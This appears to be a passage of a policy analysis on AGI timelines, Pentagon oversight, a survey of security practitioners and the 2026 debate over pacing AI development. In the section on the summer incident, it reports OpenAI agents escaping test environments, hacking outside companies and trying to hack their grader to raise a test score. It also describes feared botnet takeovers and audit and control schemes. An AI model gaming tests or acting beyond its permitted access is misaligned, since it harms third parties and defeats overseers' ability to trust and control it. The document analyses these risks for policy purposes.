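The Pentagon's record with existing AI is a reason for doubt. In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the department applies its own principles for responsible AI. The team in charge of this work had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 and did not expect to fill the rest, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A separate council on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The GAO also questioned officials on ten AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The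 Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

These findings concern today's AI and lower-ranking staff, so they are only indirect evidence about the new committee. But the understaffed team works for the chief digital and AI officer, who is one of the committee's thirteen members.

The department's leaders also care more about speed than caution. Its January 2026 AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". In September its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, rejected calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. A committee working for these leaders could still produce a good forecast, but it would have little incentive to emphasize one that supported a slowdown.

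### A survey of 111 practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, asked people who might have to act on such a forecast what they expect. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports the answers of 111 American practitioners, who completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had served or were still serving in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and people who had worked at the White House.

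IST defined an AGI-like system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence "in all domains", and an ASI-like system as one that significantly surpasses people in all of them. Respondents gave an early date, a best guess and a late date for each. The median best guess was 2032 for AGI and 2038 for the transition to superintelligence, though twenty respondents thought the transition would never happen.

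Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give five years as the median gap between AGI and superintelligence, although the median dates for the two are six years apart. Both figures can be right. For example, one person might expect AGI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2038, another might expect them in 2032 and 2036, and a third in 2040 and 2045. The median dates would be 2032 and 2038, which are six years apart, but the individual gaps would be eight, four and five years, with a median of five.

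Of the respondents, 63% expected AGI by 2032 and 80% by 2035. These figures are shares of people, but readers could easily mistake them for the probability of AGI by those years, as happened with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Someone whose best guess is 2035 thinks AGI has only about an even chance of arriving by then.

The survey describes these dates as close to those of professional forecasters, but that depends on which forecasters are chosen. It cites the AI Futures Project and the easier of two Metaculus questions, which had a median of September 2027 in mid-2026. The harder question, with a median of November 2030, is a better match. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 that same spring, although their definition also limits what the AI may cost. Two of the survey's four authors work at that institute, so the omission of its panel is surprising.

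The respondents also answered before OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and before METR published its study of Anthropic. Several said they had already shortened their timelines in recent months, and many might now choose an earlier year.

#### Who took part

IST recruited people through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others, which makes this a convenience sample. It offered $150 for completing the survey. Of the 350 people invited, 239 did not complete it, and people who worry about advanced AI may have been more willing to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions. If only 40% of those 239 expected AGI by 2035, the share among everyone invited would be about 53%, compared with 80% among those who completed the survey.

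In the foreword, retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, suggest that the sample was large enough to avoid too much bias in either direction, but a larger sample can't correct for bias caused by who chooses to answer.

The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the published methods and limitations make the survey easier to criticise than most. Readers should still be careful with the survey's more alarming claims.

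For example, the foreword says that a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. Only 56 people gave usable answers about both the risk and the level they would accept. About 34 of them put the risk at or above that level, which is 61% of the 56 but 31% of all respondents.

#### Rejecting the question

Some practitioners objected to AGI as a basis for policy. One did not consider AGI and superintelligence "useful constructs", and another argued that the armed forces can improve their capabilities without taking a view on whether AGI is likely. Several suspected AI companies of changing the definitions of these terms to attract investment.

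AGI's arrival date is irrelevant to many decisions. An officer choosing software to schedule aircraft repairs, for example, needs to know whether it works. Timing matters more for contingency plans, since the Pentagon can't sensibly prepare for AI that takes over scientific research without asking how soon that might happen. But it could ask about that specific ability without mentioning AGI.

### From a warning sign to a decision

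Forecast dates would matter less if reliable warning signs preceded AGI, because officials could postpone expensive measures until they saw them. The practitioners were evenly split on whether such signs would come first, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Only 5% were very confident.

A warning also has to leave enough time to respond. If AI went from automating research to superintelligence in under a year, a sign at the start of that year would leave time to restrict access to a model but not to build a secure datacentre. The sceptics' view therefore favours starting the slowest preparations before any sign appears, if a modest probability of needing them justifies the cost.

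When there is a sign that people are losing control of AI, someone has to report it, and an agency with the right skills has to check it. An official with enough authority then has to compare it with a threshold and choose a response, ideally one that people have rehearsed. The survey reports a shared view that the government has no framework, threshold or process for turning such a sign into a decision.

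This finding comes from written comments. The paper lists it as an area of consensus, but its fuller account suggests that only a minority raised it. The comments still deserve weight because people who have spent a decade in government know more about how their agencies make decisions than about when AGI will arrive. For the same reason, the survey is better evidence about the missing process than about 2032.

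Events soon after the survey support them. In July and August 2026 the public learned of several cases in which AI models had broken out of their test environments and acted on real computer systems. A House subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI, state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records, and campaigners asked for a federal investigation. These responses all came after the incidents and look improvised.

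METR's November study of Anthropic is a harder test because it describes a gradual change, with no single incident to investigate. Anthropic has acknowledged passing the point at which AI would let it make two years of progress in one. Section 1535 does not specify who at the Pentagon should receive such news, how they should check it or what they should do next.

#### Testing without the companies

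Checking a warning may be the hardest step. Respondents described long underinvestment in testing and said the government had no reliable way of its own to measure what the leading models can do. One complained of "no independent capacity for evaluation", which is too strong if taken literally, because the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own tests of DeepSeek's models in 2025. Anyone can test a model that is already available, but to check how much AI has sped up a company's research, officials would need the company's private data and people who can interpret it.

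Section 1533 of the same defence act covers the Pentagon's own use of AI. It requires a team to develop a standard way of assessing models by June 2027 and to assess the department's major systems by January 2028. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow about twentyfold between the law's enactment and the June 2027 deadline. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and that systems still in research don't count. A very capable model used by a small team of military hackers might therefore never get this assessment.

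The government also struggles to judge forecasts because it lacks its own evidence. Practitioners worried that officials who can't separate hype from technical fact will rely on the companies, which could then shape policy for their own profit. Anthropic and Nvidia, for example, have opposite interests and give officials opposite accounts of the next few years. Several respondents wanted companies to share more information with the government, and preferred this to a Manhattan Project, which they thought would make the government more dependent on a few firms.

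### Measures that security officials need

Even a well-staffed testing office could measure the wrong things. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published an account of a September 2025 roundtable at the Capitol, where participants argued that the usual benchmarks are poorly suited to judging strategic risk. One of their examples was the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. A high score on it is weak evidence of whether a model could help a novice make a weapon or run a long cyberattack unaided. The Future of Life Institute also funded this roundtable, so the roundtable's agreement with the IST survey about the lack of testing is not fully independent support.

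Participants wanted the government to define advanced AI by what it makes possible and to watch for specific signposts, such as AI that automates a substantial part of research and development, works autonomously for long periods or contributes meaningfully to military decisions. They advised against basing policy on any single timeline because past forecasts had been unreliable, though several noted that experts' predicted dates kept getting earlier.

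The signposts would be more useful to a defence official than an exam score, but each needs a numerical threshold. Anthropic estimates that Claude was already doing about a quarter of the company's research work in August. Officials could disagree about whether that is a substantial part or whether the share must reach half.

Measures have also improved since the roundtable. METR's study of Anthropic came close to what the participants asked for, but it relied on private evidence that the company mostly kept out of the public version. The government now needs access to such results at least as much as it needs better benchmarks.

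The Federation of American Scientists proposes secure channels through which companies could report incidents and worrying behaviour without fear of unclear or punitive responses. It also suggests a central hub, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, to combine intelligence, planning and policy analysis from across the government. Together these would help the government receive and examine warnings, but someone would still have to set the thresholds and decide who acts. The Pentagon's committee could start in its January report by naming the official who must respond if a leading AI company's rate of progress doubles, which, by METR's best estimate, has already happened at Anthropic.

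## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI development

AI models broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, which started a dispute about whether to slow AI development. The most serious case became public on 21 July, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training after the incident. Sam Altman, who had long argued for rapid development, said companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt.

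### The employees' letter

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). A few days later Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

In the request, quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praises them for separating preparations for a slowdown from a demand to slow down immediately.

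That request does not depend on a date, although people with different timelines would disagree about how quickly to build the tools. The signatories were also concerned about something narrower than AGI and closer to a Superhuman AI Researcher.

### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for an actual slowdown, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. The second is the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

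Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but he gave no probability. The forecast concerns hacking ability and poor control, so it could come true without AGI. If nothing like this has happened by September 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the agents were too weak or the companies had learned to control them.

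For the acceleration, Amodei relied on accounts by Anthropic and other companies. METR's study of Anthropic supported him eight weeks later.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators such as METR work inside it, with the kind of access its employees have. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Altman promised to do the same. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

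The second step is harder because rival companies that agree to slow down may break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

He also says he saw little sense in an earlier proposal, for a six-month pause in 2023, because the models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. On this view, a slowdown can come too early or too late, so somebody has to judge when it would become useful.

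### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much stricter proposal on 23 September. He and Representative Greg Casar had announced it three weeks earlier, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Their bill would permanently ban the development and use of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. It would also direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

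The announcement opens with frightening news about the companies rather than a forecast. A permanent ban does not require predicting when the system could be built, since it would apply whenever someone tried to build it. The pause, however, would stop work on today's most advanced models, so its benefit depends on how close those models are to something dangerous.

According to MeriTalk, the bill covers AI that surpasses human intelligence and would create a cabinet-level agency to regulate advanced AI. The agency would need a much more exact test than whether AI surpasses human intelligence, because AI already surpasses nearly everyone at mathematics, but agents still fail most of the longer research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them.

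Sanders had proposed a moratorium on datacentres earlier in the year. His office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* notes that both Demis Hassabis and Amodei had supported slowing down if others did too; neither had offered to stop alone.

### The White House response

Sanders had asked President Trump and President Xi to negotiate a pause. When Xi visited the United States in late September, the two governments instead agreed to a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step. Amodei welcomes it in his sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A hotline could keep an accident like the one in July from looking like a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the UN Security Council on 23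 September that governments should avoid new international bodies that could constrain innovation.

On 29 September the president and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei and Musk signed it, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

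1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for dangerous biological, chemical and hacking abilities.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer includes making sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", the kind of failure that occurred in July. The third resembles Amodei's first step but does not promise employee-like access. The Accord sets no limit on the pace of development, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord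 as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn these commitments into law later.

The same day, Trump issued the executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the order, which attributes the name to AI's "rapidly advancing capabilities" but cites no measurement or forecast. The newspaper describes the renaming as an attempt to improve AI's image and mentions a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter rules.

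The new name could have legal consequences. The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk. If Congress adopted the broad meaning now in use, the term would cover a government chatbot. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence would then have to explain that they did not want to ban all AI.

#### The Super Intelligence Force

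On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials. One of them, Emil Michael, is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and therefore also sits on the Pentagon's AGI committee. Another, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law and so could help or prevent an agreement between companies to slow AI development.

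The Force has 120 days to report to the president. If that period began with the announcement, it ends on 1 February 2027, one day after the Pentagon committee's deadline. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists standards for advanced models, cybersecurity and the consequences of excessive regulation among the subjects. The Force may also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards to the government. Such a requirement would partly fill the gap in warning procedures that security practitioners had described.

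The published descriptions of its task mention no date for AGI. According to MeriTalk, Senator Mark Warner approved of Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority the new role carried or whether it included reviewing the most advanced models.

### Amodei's second essay and the fourteen days

Amodei's sequel appeared on 30 November and proposes five principles for a federal law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes what each would require:

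- Companies would assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it seemed unsafe.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a better one.
- Companies would have to reach set safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

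States could pass stricter laws, and companies that obeyed the federal one would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to improve later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait may become longer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also delayed its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 employees to safety work.

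Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants AI development to stop and considers the offer of 14 days hardly worth commenting on. He imagines six further generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days per generation would add up to 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which seems close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

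These totals are still too high, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the last one. The work done during a 90-day wait would have taken 75 days with the new model, so the company loses only 15 days. Over six generations, it loses about three months under the proposed law and about two weeks under Anthropic's own rule.

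The wait would matter more if AI began to improve itself very quickly. If a new model made research five times as fast, a 90-day wait would delay research by 72 days. The proposal is therefore better described as protection against a sudden acceleration than as a way to slow progress in general. Postponing the next model by six weeks is probably the larger sacrifice, at least for now.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the proposals for risk reports and testing but doubts that they would force a careless company to change anything. He also writes that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's removal of METR's most informative evidence is consistent with his account.

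Casar objected that slowing down is not enough and repeated his call for a ban. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI will bring large benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz points out that the first reason wouldn't apply to a pause that included China, and that Amodei does not say whether he would support one.

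### From short timelines to urgent regulation

Most of the proposals for slowing AI rely on some version of the same argument:

1. AI may reach a dangerous milestone within a few years.
2. Rules take years to make.
3. If the rules come too late, nobody will be able to undo the damage.
4. Lawmakers should therefore begin before they know that the milestone is near.

The first premise is only that AGI could arrive early, which is hard to deny. Even Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to arrive late, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%.

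Amodei had made the second premise the main theme of *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June. There he compares Congress to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He writes that in only four years, AI had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the leading companies. In his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime because "passing laws can take time".

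Congress's record supports his premise. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation has largely stalled. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but the president can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The premise is weaker for the executive branch, which extended its chip controls to foreign datacentres in November without waiting for Congress.

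The third premise fits some dangers better than others. A government can compensate people who lose their jobs, but nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights. Delay also causes irreversible harm. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who accepts that forecast should expect a year's delay to result in many deaths. Amodei argues, as he must, that the delay prevents something worse.

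The argument also holds only if a rule made now would reduce the danger. A badly designed law could fail to cover the most dangerous systems, or slow American companies while others continued.

### The case for moving faster

The administration has similar expectations of AI's power but draws the opposite conclusion. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying in an interview that "The risk of not being first is high". Trump has argued that U.S. restrictions would benefit China, and promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry. He thinks the existing civil and criminal courts can deal with any harm. According to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026), Vice President Vance also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

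Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, rejected a slowdown in September and said that the American industry was ahead and would stay ahead, according to MeriTalk. He said up to 2 million people a week now use the department's AI platform, compared with about 80,000 who used any AI before.

This argument also rests on three premises: that the first country to build very powerful AI gains a decisive advantage, that China would not wait if the United States slowed down, and that American companies can control what they build. An early date for AGI makes the first two matter more, but it also makes regulation more urgent, so a better forecast alone would not settle the dispute. A late date weakens both arguments. For example, a seven-month lead in 2026 may be worth little if AGI comes in 2050.

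The two sides disagree mainly about the third premise. If American companies might lose control of their models, developing AGI first could lead the United States to have the first accident. In the Accord, the White House asks for audits but does not require them, which suggests that it takes this risk somewhat seriously.

Stanley's confidence in the American lead also helps Amodei's case. If a mandatory wait delayed American companies by the full 90 days and Chinese companies not at all, a lead of about seven months would shrink to four. If the older models were nearly as useful in research, the delay would be much shorter, perhaps a couple of weeks. Either delay would still leave the United States ahead if it happened once, but repeated delays could use up the lead, which is why Amodei combines pacing with tighter export controls. A full pause that applied only to American companies would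 be much harder to defend on these figures.

### How much the median matters

Suppose a rule would take two years from December 2026 to pass and come into force. Assume, for simplicity, that the chance of the milestone arriving is the same in every year in which it has not yet arrived. If the median wait is *m* years, the chance that it arrives within *T* years is 1 − 2^(−*T*/*m*). Setting *T* = 2 gives the chance that it arrives before the rule takes effect.

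With a median of mid-2028, *m* is 1.5. If *T* is 2, the exponent is −1.33 and the chance is 60%. The last column of the table shows the chance that the milestone arrives in the third year, which is the risk lawmakers would take by starting a year later.

| Median date | Median wait | Chance of arrival before the rule is in force | Chance of arrival in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 1.5 years | 60% | 15% |
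| Mid-2032 | 5.5 years | 22% | 9% |
| Mid-2050 | 23.5 years | 6% | 3% |

If the rule took only one year, the chances that it would come too late would fall to 37%, 12% and 3%. Making rules faster therefore helps most when the median is early.

A very early median forecast can weaken the case for legislation. If the median is mid-2027, the milestone has about a 94% chance of arriving before the rule, and starting a year later adds only about 5 percentage points to that risk. Someone who accepts that forecast should put most of their effort into measures that can start at once, such as voluntary limits or an executive order. Hurrying a new law is most worthwhile if the median is one to several years away.

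The three dates come from forecasts of different milestones. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder was mid-2028. The security practitioners gave 2032 for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 for a stricter version of AGI, and only assuming it arrives this century. All three could be right, so an official should first decide which milestone the rule is meant to precede. A waiting period for self-improving AI has to take effect before research is automated, and rules against AI-assisted hacking may already be late.

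The assumption of a constant chance also fits some forecasters badly. For someone whose median is 2050, it implies nearly a one-in-three chance of AGI by 2039, but the institute's experts gave only about 20%. They presumably think much work has to come first, so the formula's two-year figure of 6% is probably too high for them. For Erdil, the formula's figure is too low. A median of 2040 implies a 10% chance within two years, half of what he gives for an intelligence explosion. When a forecaster has stated a probability for the next two years, officials should use that figure instead of the formula.

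### Resilience instead of emergency measures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University reject the expectation that both sides share. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, turning them into useful products, and adopting those products. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals.

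They also doubt that greater intelligence would automatically give an AI power over people. Companies can audit and monitor a system and restrict what it can reach, even if they can't be sure that its goals are good. The July incident shows that one leading company did not do this well enough, but better restrictions might still work.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning policies that limit the damage from many kinds of surprise. Examples include stronger computer defences, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and research that reduces uncertainty about AI. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few approved developers, because this concentrates power and makes everyone depend on those developers' security. They argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence will have made AI's ordinary harms worse.

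Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption is strongest for the wider economy, where AI has so far had no large effect on GDP or employment, and weakest inside the AI companies. A researcher at Anthropic can start using a new Claude model without the delays of refitting a factory or getting a hospital to agree, and METR thought AI had caused most of the recent speed-up there. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that faster research produces only methods, which other organisations still have to turn into products and adopt. That is a good reply about economic effects, but AI agents could attack computers without other organisations adopting them first.

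The practical disagreement is smaller than the theoretical one. Risk assessments, outside evaluators and duties to report breaches would help a government learn what is happening, whether AGI is near or far. Resilience fits these measures much more naturally than it fits waiting periods, safety thresholds that stop development, or a ban.

#### When a long timeline is still short

In her essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, disputes the idea that a late forecast is a reason to ignore the subject. A "long" timeline used to mean human-level AI in thirty years or more, if ever. By 2025 many prominent sceptics were talking about ten or twenty years. Toner argues that governments can therefore no longer dismiss human-level AI as science fiction.

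Under the same simplification, a median wait of 15 years gives about a 9% chance within two years and 37% within ten. Those figures justify training government experts and building good tests, which both take a long time, but they are a poor reason for an emergency pause because there would probably be time to write careful rules first.

Toner's description fits well-known sceptics better than it fits the surveys. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still put AGI about 24 years away, but even that is within the careers of officials now entering government.

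### Rules triggered by capability

Lawmakers could avoid choosing a date by passing a rule that takes effect when AI reaches a stated level of ability. The AI Futures Project similarly defines pacing as controlling when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. Someone who expects AI to reach that level in 2050 could accept the rule because it would have little effect until then.

The best-known bill of this kind is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing a system. Testers would look for signs that people could lose control of the system or that an enemy could turn it into a weapon. A company that released a system without complying would face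 a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress.

The bill requires testing based on the computation used to train a system, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and considers capability only in the tests themselves. Computation is easier to measure than capability, but it becomes a worse guide to capability as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer can match a 10²⁶-operation model two years later with about 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold.

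A trigger based directly on capability would avoid that problem but would be harder to measure. If the law had used Anthropic's own threshold, a doubling of its rate of progress, METR's figure of 1.97 would have put the company just below it in August. METR's overall estimate in November was so uncertain that honest evaluators might have disagreed about whether the law applied. A company that measured its own progress would also have a reason to prefer a lower figure.

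These disputes are still easier to resolve than a disagreement between forecasts of 2028 and 2050, because evaluators with enough access can test what a system can do now. The law could make them easier to resolve by using several measures, or by bringing in outside testers while a system is still some way below the threshold.

Even with a trigger, the government has to act early, because it must hire the testers, secure access to the companies and decide what happens when a model passes the threshold. If that takes two years, the same calculation gives the chance that the capability arrives before anyone is ready to measure it. The Hawley–Blumenthal and Sanders bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one.
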